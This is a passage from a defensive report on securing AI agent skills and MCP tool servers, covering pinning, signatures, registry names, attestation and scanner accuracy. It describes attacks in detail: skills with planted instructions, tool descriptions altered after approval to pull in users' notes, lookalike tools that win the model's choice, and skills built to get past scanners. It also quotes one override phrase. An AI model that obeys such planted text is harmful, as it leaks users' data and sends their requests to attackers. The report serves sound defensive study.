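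Small organisations can also pin skills without a publisher's or marketplace's help. Alfred and Bob's firm, Workloft, recorded digests for all 60 skills, plugins and tool-server packages on its main agent machine (*We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, 2026). A script compares them every day and lists any files that have changed. It gave the right answer in all ten of their test cases, such as an extra line in a skill's instructions. Because the script only sends alerts, a changed skill could run for up to a day before anyone heard about it. Somebody still has to read each change to judge whether it is safe.

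**Waiting** gives other people time to discover a harmful update. Workloft waits 14 days before it approves a changed skill, unless somebody gives a written reason to go faster. This delay would have kept out the malicious TanStack packages and the two on PyPI, all of which researchers found within hours. It would not have stopped the Paperclip clone. A user who had installed the clean version and waited 14 days to approve the harmful update would have accepted it on 25 July, eight days before its removal. Waiting also delays security fixes, so an exception for urgent updates is sensible.

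Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the two marketplaces with vulnerable skills **host copies** of the skills themselves. This removes the risk that a link will lead to a different owner, but users then have to trust the marketplace not to alter its copies. Every way of installing a skill also needs to use the hosted copies. SkillsDirectory offered downloads from its own website, but its command-line tool still fetched files from GitHub.

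**Putting outside content in the folder** is the only remedy in the table that deals with AIR's test. The skill would have had to include Stitch's setup guide, and AIR couldn't have changed the guide without publishing a new version. However, the copy would go out of date, and some content has to be live, such as the forecast Mira's skill needs. Her script could reduce the risk by accepting only numbers and a few expected words from the weather service, so that the reply couldn't carry instructions to the agent. A marketplace would also struggle to enforce the rule, since a skill can word an instruction to visit an outside page in many ways.

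Signed releases help most when users already know which publisher they want and have the right key. They also work well with pinning. Tom could accept any version of an NVIDIA skill that NVIDIA had signed, but pin a skill from an unknown publisher to a single digest.

### What marketplaces and the specification require

Marketplaces have grown much faster than their requirements. skills.sh listed 86,800 skills in March 2026 and, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, now has more than a million. The entries for the first three services below come from Holzbauer and colleagues' study in the spring:

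| Service | What a publisher needs | Where the files are |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | A GitHub account | ClawHub's servers |
| SkillsDirectory | A GitHub account, and the operators' approval | GitHub, with downloads on the website too |
| skills.sh | No login | GitHub |
| GitHub's gh skill | A GitHub repository and a skill in the standard format | GitHub |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | A place in NVIDIA's own release process, and an OMS signature | GitHub |

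skills.sh adds a skill to its index when somebody installs it with the command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on. The publisher doesn't have to register or even know about the listing. GitHub checks the format of skills published with its command and recommends security settings such as protected tags, but doesn't require them. It also warns users that it hasn't verified the skills and advises them to inspect the contents first.

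Of the five, only NVIDIA's catalogue requires a signature for listing. Its daily sync leaves out any skill without a signature file.

The Agent Skills specification requires only a name and a description. An optional metadata field can hold an author and a version number, but these are plain text, so the stranger behind city-weather1 could enter "Mira" as the author. The specification has no field for a digest or a signature, but it allows extra files in the folder, so NVIDIA could add skill.oms.sig without breaking the format. An agent that follows the specification can load the skill without checking that file.

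## How can an agent tell who runs a tool server?

The official registry checks which GitHub account or web domain is publishing a tool server before listing it, so users can look this up. But if the server runs on someone else's machine, almost nothing in use today shows which program that machine is running. The operator can change the program, or the tool descriptions that guide the agent, after the user has approved the server. A verified publisher name also gives little protection if the agent's software lets the language model pick a lookalike tool from another server.

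### Names in the MCP Registry

The MCP Registry is the official public list of tool servers. Each record gives a server's name, a description, and the package or web address where agents can find it. The registry stores no program code. Anyone can publish, but the first part of the name depends on what the publisher can prove, according to the documentation of Model Context Protocol:

| Name begins with | What the publisher has to do |
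|---|---|
| io.github.mira/ | Log in to GitHub as mira |
| io.github.weathercorp/ | Prove ownership of the GitHub organisation weathercorp |
| com.example/ | Prove control of the domain example.com |

Ordinary members of a GitHub organisation can no longer publish under its name, so they can't overwrite its records.

To prove control of a domain, Mira would generate a key pair and publish the public key, either in the domain's DNS records (its entries in the internet's directory of names) or in a file at a fixed address on its website. When she logs in, her publishing tool signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the DNS records, so a key she has retired keeps working until she deletes it from there.

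GitHub login is simpler. Suppose Mira turns city-weather into a tool server that runs on the user's machine, and distributes it through npm. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* sets out the steps:

1. She adds a line to the npm package that gives the server's name as io.github.mira/city-weather, and publishes the package.
2. She writes a file called server.json with the same name, a description, a version number and the name of the npm package.
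3. She runs the registry's publishing tool, which sends her to GitHub to log in. The registry now lets her publish under io.github.mira/.
4. She submits server.json. The registry compares the name with her login and with the line in the npm package, and lists the server if both match.

Tom's software can then look up the record and install the package from npm.

The login stops a stranger from publishing under Mira's name. The line in the package stops him from listing her package as io.github.stranger/city-weather. But he can copy her code, add a backdoor, and publish the result as his own package under his own name. Both checks pass, and Tom finds two weather servers with verified names. To choose between them, Tom has to know Mira's GitHub username.

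The name also passes to whoever next owns the account or domain. Researchers showed that strangers could register abandoned GitHub usernames behind skills on skills.sh. Someone who registered the abandoned username behind a tool server could presumably publish under the server's old name, as could the buyer of a lapsed domain.

### What the registry leaves to others

The registry opened as a preview on 8 September 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2025) warned that breaking changes might follow. According to its documentation, it is still a preview, its data may be reset, and it isn't guaranteed to stay online. It has nevertheless grown quickly. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026.

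The operators of the Model Context Protocol registry remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but the project tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, and to marketplaces that reuse its list of servers. Socket, a software security company, quotes Tadas Antanavicius, a registry maintainer, as saying that the project had put off code scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions until after its first version.

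Relying on package registries works only for servers that have a package. In Kraishan's data, about 27 per cent of the version records listed no package. Most of these presumably point to remote servers, whose code never reaches a package registry.

The makers of agent software still have to decide which records to show, whether to remember what the user approved, and whether to warn about changes.

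### Local servers and remote servers

A local tool server is a program on Tom's disk, so his software can check its signature and provenance and pin its digest, as with any other package. Pinning the version number alone may not be enough. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded how 18 tool servers answered a set of test requests, then repeated the requests 24 hours and 22 days later. Four npm servers had to be reinstalled in between, and although the recorded versions were used, three tools behaved differently afterwards. A likely cause is that npm fetched newer versions of the servers' dependencies, which pinning the server's version doesn't cover.

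With a remote server, Tom has only an address. Suppose Mira runs city-weather at weather.example.com. When Tom's software connects, the server presents a web certificate, like the one behind the padlock in a browser. A certificate authority issues one after checking, usually automatically, that the applicant controls the domain. This lets Tom's software confirm that it has reached whoever controls weather.example.com and that nobody in between can read or alter the traffic. The certificate usually doesn't show who that is, and it never shows what the program does. The stranger could buy the similar-looking domain weather-example.com and get a valid certificate for it within minutes.

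Many remote servers also ask the user to log in through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. This protects the server by confirming that Tom's agent may act for him. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the login stays valid even if the provider replaces the program, returns to an old version with a security hole, or passes requests to an undisclosed third party.

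A registry record helps show who runs a server if the record's name is based on a domain name. If com.example/city-weather points to weather.example.com, somebody who controlled example.com published the record. A record under a GitHub name such as io.github.mira has no such link to the server address it lists. According to Model Context Protocol, several publishers can list the same address, and a shared address shows neither ownership nor endorsement. A stranger could therefore list Mira's real address under his own name, wait until people had installed it, and then publish a new version that points to his machine.

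Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Software that saved the old address would keep using it, while software that looks the name up again would follow the move without telling the user.

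### When a description changes after approval

In the list that a tool server sends to the agent, each tool has a name, a description, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. Agent software often asks the user to approve a tool the first time and then remembers the approval by name. This makes possible what security researchers call a rug pull:

1. On Monday the weather server offers a tool called get_forecast, with the description "Returns tomorrow's forecast for a city." Tom approves it.
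2. On Thursday the operator adds a sentence telling the agent to read the user's notes first and include them in the request.
3. Tom's agent fetches the list again. The model reads the new description and may send the notes. Tom sees no prompt, because he has already approved get_forecast.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reported in March that agent software did not alert users to such changes. Users can't find them in the registry either, because none of the 72,606 version records Kraishan collected contains tool descriptions.

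Tom's software could catch the change in step 2 without any help from the publisher. It would compute

approved = Hash(name, description, schema)

when Tom approves the tool, and compare the result each time it fetches the list. But honest publishers change their tools constantly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of a collection of tool servers and found that publishers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. If every change caused a prompt, many users would probably stop reading them.

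It's also unclear how common the attack is. Kraishan searched the public source code of 14,353 registered servers for descriptions with openly malicious instructions and found none. The search would have missed disguised wording, and it couldn't cover servers with no public source code, whose users have the least other evidence to judge them by.

A digest of the description also stays the same if only the program behind it changes. The operator of the weather server could start keeping a copy of each request without changing the description.

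### Signing the descriptions

A digest can show that a description has changed, but not who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign each tool's description, schema, version number and required permissions together. The agent's software would work through these checks:

1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key, and rejects the tool if this fails.
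2. If the user has approved the tool before, it compares the version and digest with the approved ones. A new version needs fresh approval, and so does any change made under an old version number.
3. If the software receives an older version than the approved one, it follows a set policy, which may be to allow it, warn the user or block it.

The software still needs the right public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest distributing keys with the agent's software, through a trusted list, or through certificate authorities. They also describe a variant in which an OAuth login provider vouches for each version of a tool.

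The signed text can include a digest of the technical interface of the service behind the tool, so that changing the interface also requires approval. It can't include a digest of the program actually running on somebody else's machine. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly adds code to search the user's documents but keeps the old version number. Their scheme would catch this only if the description or the interface also changed, and a dishonest provider could leave both the same.

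*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing a manifest for each tool call, which records the request, the chosen tool, its permitted scope and the time. Software around the agent checks the manifest against a policy, signs it, verifies it before the tool runs and adds it to a Merkle-tree log. This can stop somebody from altering or replaying a request on its way to the tool, and it leaves evidence for auditors, but it doesn't show who runs the server. In tests with up to 50,000 records, the system rejected more than 98.7 per cent of those that were expired, malformed, replayed or against policy.

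*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signing every message between agent and server and protecting the tool descriptions as well. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish a document describing itself at a fixed web address. The agent's software would check this document before connecting.

### Proving which program is running

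Some processors can produce evidence of what a remote machine is running, a technique called remote attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how it works. For a tool server, the steps would be:

1. The processor loads the server's program into an isolated area of memory that even the machine's own operating system can't read or modify.
2. It computes a digest of the loaded program, known as the measurement.
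3. It signs a statement containing the measurement, a random number chosen by Tom's software, and the key that protects the connection. The random number shows that the statement is fresh, and the key ties it to this connection.
4. Tom's software checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, which is the trust root here. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects.

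Somebody has to supply that expected value. A careful user would read the source code, compile it and compute the digest, but *They don't care about this* (2026) describes this as beyond most end users. A prototype, co-browser's *attestable-mcp-server*, makes it easier by building the program publicly on GitHub's machines, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare the digests. A match shows that the server is running that program but, as with a signature, doesn't show that the program is harmless.

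A check made when the agent connects can also be out of date by the time it calls a tool. Ding and colleagues therefore require a recent attestation for risky calls. A separate service issues a short-lived permit tied to one program, one tool and a limited range of arguments, and a gate checks the permit just before the tool runs. They compared the full system with four weaker ones on four harmless and six hostile scenarios, each repeated ten times. Only the full system blocked all the attacks, and it let every harmless task through. Its 95th-percentile latency was 25.7 per cent higher than that of OAuth alone.

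These results come from a prototype, and the main experiments simulated the login and the attestation. The design assumes that nobody can bypass the gate, which the provider or its hosting platform controls. It therefore suits an honest provider whose server an intruder has taken over. If the provider is dishonest, the gate protects Tom only if someone else runs it.

Hardware is also vulnerable to a dishonest owner. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, notes that researchers extracted the signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which the operator of a tool server may well have. Hosting the server with a large cloud company would remove that access, but Tom would then have to trust the cloud company as well.

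None of these proposals appears to be in general use:

| Check | What Tom would learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Registry name | Which account or domain published the record | In use, as a preview |
| Web certificate | That the server controls its domain | In general use |
| Signed descriptions (Bhatt and colleagues) | Who wrote a description, and whether it has changed | Demonstration code; publishers and agent makers would both have to adopt it |
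| Signed messages (Sharif) | Whether somebody altered a message or description | Draft, expired in September 2026 |
| Signed call records (Jamshidi and colleagues) | Whether his own side authorised a call | Laboratory tests |
| Document checked before connecting (*Attested Tool-Server Admission*) | Whether the server meets his software's conditions | Reference software; public tool servers published no such documents as of May 2026 |
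| Attestation for each call (Ding and colleagues) | Which program handles the call | Prototype, partly simulated |

### When the model picks the wrong server

An agent often connects to several tool servers at once, and its language model chooses among all their tools. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested whether a hostile server could attract requests meant for an honest one. The attacker only ran a second server and chose how to describe its tool.

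The honest server offered a tool called data_fetch_and_store, which fetched a dataset and saved it to a destination. The hostile tool's name was either copied from the honest tool or unrelated. Its description was copied, unrelated, or a version of the original with added claims such as "officially verified". Its schema either matched the honest tool's or asked for unrelated arguments. Combining these options gave twelve conditions. For every condition, the researchers gave each of five models ten differently worded requests and repeated each request five times, for 50 trials per model.

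The table shows how often each model chose the hostile tool in six of the twelve conditions. The figures in brackets are the share of trials in which the model asked the user for clarification. In all other trials it chose the honest tool.

| Name | Description | Schema | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Unrelated | Different | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% (20%) | 0% (2%) |
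| Copied | Copied | Different | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (46%) | 0% (22%) |
| Copied | Unrelated | Matching | 12% | 40% | 28% | 60% (22%) | 0% (22%) |
| Copied | Copied | Matching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% (16%) | 6% (94%) |
| Copied | With added claims | Matching | 96% | 100% | 100% | 70% (30%) | 26% (74%) |
| Unrelated | With added claims | Matching | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% (56%) | 0% (22%) |

Copying only the name had almost no effect. When the name and description were both copied, no model chose the hostile tool if its arguments differed from the original's, but models chose it 78 per cent of the time on average if the arguments matched. The last row shows that the attacker doesn't need to copy the name, so a rule against duplicate names would not be enough.

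Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. When the hostile tool matched the genuine one in everything visible, three models still chose the hostile tool every time, so mentioning the provider didn't help them.

However, if two tools have the same name, description and schema, a model has no good reason to prefer either, so one might expect an even split. The 100 per cent rate suggests that something else decided the choice, perhaps the order in which the software listed the tools. In another setup, the legitimate tool might win just as consistently, for an equally arbitrary reason.

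The exact rates are also unstable. In a repeat of the fully copied condition, Gemini chose the hostile tool in 88 per cent of trials. When the attacker offered ten tools instead of one, with a copied name, an unrelated description and a matching schema, Qwen's rate rose from 40 to 100 per cent while DeepSeek's fell from 28 per cent to zero. The study covered one task and one pair of servers, and other models may behave differently. The researchers also assumed that the user had already connected the hostile server, which might have offered something useful but unrelated when it was connected.

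Claude Sonnet 5 mostly asked the user instead of guessing. This is safer, but Tom can answer sensibly only if his software shows him who publishes each tool.

### Enforcing the publisher's name

Suppose Tom has connected both Mira's weather server and the stranger's, and both have verified registry names. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a server, and the tool entries that the model reads need not include a verified publisher. The registry's check may then have no effect on which server receives the request.

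Adding the publisher's name to the text the model reads would help only a little. The model might ignore it, and a hostile description can also contain claims of approval. In the fully copied condition, adding such claims raised Claude's rate of choosing the hostile tool from 6 to 26 per cent. A dependable check has to be ordinary program code that runs after the model has chosen and before the request leaves the machine. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest identifiers that tie each tool to its provider, together with signed manifests and digests of the schemas. Kraishan recommends that agent software remember a server's host and package digest from first use. Put together, the software could work like this:

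1. When Tom connects a server, the software records its verified publisher, its web address or package digest, and a digest of each tool's description and schema.
2. It identifies every tool by server and name together. Mira's get_forecast and the stranger's are then two different tools, even if their descriptions are identical.
3. Tom sets a rule that weather requests go to Mira's server. If the model picks the stranger's tool, the software blocks the call or asks Tom, showing both publishers.
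4. If Mira's server moves to a new host or changes a description, the software stops and asks before using it again.

VS Code can already refuse to install servers that aren't on a company's approved list. However, the fingerprint GitHub uses for such lists is based on a server's address or package name, so it stays the same when the program changes.

The third step is the hardest to apply. When Tom asks whether he needs an umbrella, he doesn't name a provider, and he is unlikely to write rules for every kind of request. It would be more realistic to require rules only for tools that can do serious damage, such as those that send email, move money or read private files. A company's administrators could write the rules once for all its staff. The rules would ensure that a request reaches the chosen publisher's server, but that server could still misuse it, as the signed tool did when it leaked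 data in Aun and colleagues' experiments.

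## Can scanning or review show what a signature cannot?

A scan or review can find evidence that a component is harmful, which a signature cannot do. However, attackers can test their skills against a scanner until one gets through, and where malicious skills are rare, most of the skills a scanner flags are harmless. A reviewer can sign the result, but the signed statement applies to only one version of the skill and becomes less reliable with age.

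### Five kinds of check

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known malware | Antivirus engines compare files and web addresses with records of earlier attacks | New malware, and harmful instructions in ordinary English |
| Rules over code and text | A program searches for patterns, such as a command that reads a password file | Attacks that match no rule, and the reason a pattern is there |
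| A language model reading the skill | The model judges what the skill would do | Files it can't read, and harm that comes with a plausible explanation |
| Test runs | An agent uses the skill in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) while software records what it does | Behaviour that waits for a certain date, user or request |
| Human review | A person reads the files and asks what the skill is for | Text the screen doesn't display, and anything the reviewer has no time to read |

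Many scanners combine the second and third kinds. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches a skill for 530 patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model. The paper tests it on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that other researchers had written by hand. The patterns alone caught 135 of the malicious skills but also flagged 406 harmless ones. Adding the language model cut the harmless skills flagged to about 17, but the scanner then caught only about 115 malicious ones, because the model wrongly cleared about 20 that the patterns had caught.

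The model's answers also varied. Three runs over the same files gave 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, although the AI company may have updated the model between runs.

### Why instructions are harder to judge than code

Code that copies a password file to an unknown address is almost always malicious, but whether a written instruction is malicious often depends on who wrote it and what the user expects. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a skill for sending sales emails that told the agent to blind-copy every message, with a research spreadsheet, to an outside address. A company that archives its own correspondence might write the same instruction with its own address. Another skill, which looked up health statistics, told the agent to report that Nigeria had no malaria. It contained no hostile code and stole nothing, so a scanner could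 detect the problem only by checking the claim against facts about malaria.

Unit 42 points out that a skill's behaviour is split between its metadata, its code and its instructions. Its researchers compare the abilities a skill declares with the ones it uses, from a fixed list of 29. This should work well against advanced attacks but badly against basic ones, since *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, 2026) reports undocumented abilities in all of the advanced attacks and none of the basic ones. It should also work badly against the ClawHub attackers of early 2026, who openly listed their malware as a prerequisite.

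Legitimate skills can also look dangerous. Anthropic's official skills for Office documents contain a script that makes another program load an extra library when it starts. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) says that it is hard to imagine anything more suspicious in a skill, but that the script probably works around a restriction in Anthropic's own sandbox.

### How ClawHub checks uploads

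After the campaign of early 2026, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal. OpenClaw describes the process:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into an archive in a fixed way, so that the same upload always produces the same digest.
2. It looks up the digest in VirusTotal's database, and uploads the archive if VirusTotal has not analysed it before.
3. Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model tool, reads the whole package and summarises what it does.
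4. ClawHub approves a skill with a benign result, attaches a warning to a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

OpenClaw warned users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". By April, ClawHub had added its own rules for code, a search for injected instructions and a separate language-model assessment, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Tencent thought these layers could stop attacks like the February campaign.

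The next version, ClawScan, combines three scanners: VirusTotal, ClawHub's own rules, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risks such as hidden instructions or more access than a skill needs. An OpenAI agent weighs their results together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings can't block a skill on their own. ClawHub publishes the verdict with a skill card that lists the skill's publisher, origin, capabilities and ClawScan findings. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details itself rather than copying them from the publisher's description.

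*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, analysed ClawScan's verdicts on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. Most of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, so they were studying their own system.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by ClawHub's rules | Flagged by SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
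| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

The scanners rarely agreed. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, and 81.9 per cent of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner. Koc and colleagues say this is because each scanner examines different things, and conclude that a registry shouldn't rely on any single one.

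That conclusion is reasonable, but the 6.8 per cent in the last row is weak evidence for it. The researchers treat this figure as a sign that SkillSpector doesn't detect the kind of evidence that leads to a malicious verdict. Yet they also report that 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 that did have a result.

The verdicts are not an independent standard either, because a language model produced them after seeing the scanners' results, and the released data has no human labels. "Suspicious" means only that somebody should check the skill before trusting it. One skill labeled suspicious was a remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not clearly disclosed that it could also take commands through Telegram.

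### NVIDIA's release order

NVIDIA checks its own skills in a fixed order before publishing them. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* ties each step to one question:

| Step | Question | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Is the skill safe to run? | SkillSpector's report |
| Duplicate check | Does the catalogue already have one like it? | A report on overlapping skills |
| Live evaluation | Does the skill improve an agent's work? | Benchmark scores |
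| Skill card | What does it do, and who owns it? | A card that the author writes and a reviewer checks |
| Signature | Is this the folder that passed review? | The signature file, skill.oms.sig |

After the scan, the author has to fix each high-risk finding or record why it is acceptable. In the live evaluation, agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, once with the skill and once without, and the difference in scores measures the skill's contribution. If Tom's agent could already answer questions about umbrellas correctly, city-weather would fail this test even if it were harmless. Because the scores measure only quality, a skill that did its job well and secretly copied a file could still pass unless somebody also examined its network traffic.

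The signature must come last because any later change to the folder would invalidate it. It also covers the skill card and the benchmark results when they are in the folder, so nobody can attach a favourable report to a different version. NVIDIA allows the full scan report to be linked rather than included, in which case the signature doesn't protect the report's contents.

### What the tests and audits found

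Snyk's February 2026 audit covered 3,984 skills, drawn from ClawHub's whole history and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. Its detectors, which combined language models with fixed rules, found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4 per cent. Snyk confirmed that 76 skills were malicious, and at least eight of those were still on ClawHub when it published.

All 76 had set off the detectors for malicious code and for suspicious downloads. The researchers confirmed only skills that the scan had already flagged, so this doesn't show that the detectors catch every malicious skill. The top 100 skills on skills.sh had no critical findings. Snyk credits popularity and community curation for this, but warns that it didn't scan the rest of that marketplace.

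VirusTotal's study is larger and drew on skills submitted to its own service. It classified 6,637 of 35,878 skills as malicious, and 62 per cent of those contained no malicious code, only harmful written instructions. Most did not hide the harmful part, so a careful reader could have found it. In 90 of the malicious skills (1.4 per cent), the author had hidden the instruction from people viewing the page but not from the agent. VirusTotal therefore recommends reviewing the raw file instead of the formatted page. A few of the 90 were demonstrations with harmless payloads, including one that only opened the Calculator program.

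In June 2026 Trail of Bits researchers wrote four openly malicious skills and got them past ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner, and the three services that scan skills.sh: Gen, Socket and Snyk. They did not try every skill on every scanner. Three of the four skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build, and the first attempt got past ClawHub's checks. One skill redirected the user's package managers to a server that an attacker could control. Cisco's scanner rated it safe, raising only a low-level concern that it might reveal a company's internal network.

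Four skills are too few to show how often scanners stop ordinary criminals. The version of ClawHub's checks that the researchers describe had only two parts, so it seems to predate SkillSpector's arrival. The researchers could read the source code of some of the scanners they were trying to defeat, but a real attacker can do the same and keep revising a skill until it passes. Trail of Bits sent Cisco improvements but says they don't stop all four skills. It advises organisations to choose skills from known sources, pin their versions, and control who can add new ones.

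Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one of the criminals' fake "improved" coding skills also passed three security scans and was still listed on skills.sh. Constantin reports that AIR's test skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, among others, in June, before AIR changed the linked page.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Two more estimates of how many skills are malicious also differ. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET examined about 900,000 skills and called around 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, cites an NVIDIA research collection in which a quarter of the skills were vulnerable and one in twenty was probably malicious.

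| Source | Skills examined | Risky, vulnerable or suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk, February | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical finding | 1.9%, confirmed by hand |
| Koc and colleagues, May | 67,453 | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| ESET, July | About 900,000 | About 2.8% | About 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | Not given | 18.5% |
| NVIDIA's research collection | Not given | About 25% | About 5% |

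The third column mostly describes risk rather than intent. An honest author can write a vulnerable skill, for example by telling the agent to paste a password into a command. Snyk found careless handling of passwords and keys in 7.1 per cent of ClawHub's skills. Whether such a skill counts as suspicious depends on the scanner's rules, which explains how the share of suspicious skills can be 2.8 per cent in one study and 37.8 per cent in another.

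The shares of malicious skills differ mainly because the collections differ. People often send a file to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, so the 18.5 per cent found there is not the share in any marketplace. Koc and colleagues counted only skills that were public at the end of May, months after ClawHub had begun blocking those with a malicious verdict. Removals also affect the shares, as they did the early ClawHub counts. Liu reports that 93.6 per cent of the malicious skills in that study disappeared within 30 days of the researchers' warning.

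In a marketplace that already removes known malware, the best estimate is probably that fewer than 1 per cent of skills are malicious. However, the two lowest figures come largely from automated checks and leave out whatever those checks missed. Many of the companies that publish high figures also sell or promote scanners.

### What a flag tells the user

If a scanner flags city-weather, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the skill is malicious from the share s of all skills that are malicious, the share d of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and the share f of harmless skills that it flags.

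P(malicious | flagged) = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Take an invented marketplace of 10,000 skills in which 0.3 per cent are malicious, the share ClawScan found. It has 30 malicious skills and 9,970 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues measured d and f for their own scanner and two others, ClawVet and Cisco's, on the same 1,650 skills:

| Scanner | Catches (d) | False alarms (f) | Malicious skills flagged, of 30 | Harmless skills flagged, of 9,970 | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
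|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 23 | 113 | 17% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 47.3% | 17.4% | 14 | 1,735 | 0.8% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% | 27 | 5,025 | 0.5% |

Even with the best scanner, five out of six flagged skills are harmless. If 12 per cent of the skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub in February, 90 per cent of the same scanner's flags would be correct. As a marketplace removes more malware, a larger share of the scanner's remaining flags are therefore false.

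A clean result helps a little. After SkillGate passes a skill, the chance that it is malicious falls from 0.3 to about 0.07 per cent. This holds only if attackers haven't tested their skills against the scanner first, as Yang and colleagues assume. SkillGate's real detection rate may also be lower, because they designed it themselves and the 150 malicious skills in the test were invented rather than captured from criminals.

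At Workloft, the small firm that pinned its own skills, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector's fixed rules, without its language model, over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files (*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*). They read all 276 high or critical findings and judged none malicious. Seven accurately described risky settings or habits, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of these came from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against obeying it.

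They also planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner caught nine. Used as a gate, it would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, so Alfred and Bob treat a block as a request for human review. Churchill reports a similar result from an earlier trial at the same firm, in which SkillSpector advised against installing 15 of 53 skills, nearly all of them official plugins from the makers of the firm's own tools. Results from one firm are weak evidence about the scanner in general, but both trials fit the arithmetic above.

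### Turning a review into a signed attestation

Suppose Nadia, an independent reviewer, reads version 1.0 of city-weather and finds nothing wrong. If she writes "city-weather is safe" on a website, Tom can't tell which version she read, and an intruder on the site could change her words. She can solve both problems with an attestation. The details here are invented:

| Field | Nadia's entry |
|---|---|
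| Digest | The SHA-256 digest of the version 1.0 archive |
| Scope | All files read by hand; one test run; the weather service itself not examined |
| Tools | The name and version of each scanner and language model |
| Result | No harmful behaviour found; one low-risk finding accepted, with the reason |
| Date and expiry | 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027 |

She signs all five fields together. Tom's software checks her signature with a public key Tom already accepts and compares the signed digest with the digest of the archive it received. It also confirms that the attestation hasn't expired and that the scope and result meet Tom's rules. The attestation doesn't apply to version 1.1, which has a different digest.

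An attestation can also go out of date when the file hasn't changed, because the pages a skill fetches and the model that reads it can both change. Researchers might also discover a kind of attack that Nadia didn't know to look for. An expiry date forces somebody to review the file again, and Nadia should also be able to withdraw the attestation early. After it expires, it is still true that Nadia found nothing harmful in December, but Tom's software no longer treats that as current evidence.

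How long a verdict should stand depends on how much work it takes to repeat the check. ClawHub can rescan its skills every day because a program does the work, whereas Nadia might manage two readings a year. Koc and colleagues recommend that future releases of their data include scanner versions, run times and model versions, since the scanners change too. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a new verdict reflects a change in the skill or in the scanner.

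ClawHub had only proposed the signing step when Koc and colleagues took their snapshot, so users had to trust its servers to deliver the right skill card. NVIDIA's signature ties the evidence in a skill's folder to one set of files, but its pipeline sets no date for repeating the scan. Signing also doesn't improve a scan's judgement, so Cisco's "safe" result for Trail of Bits' skill would still have been wrong if it had been signed.

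## Who should vouch for a third-party skill or tool server?

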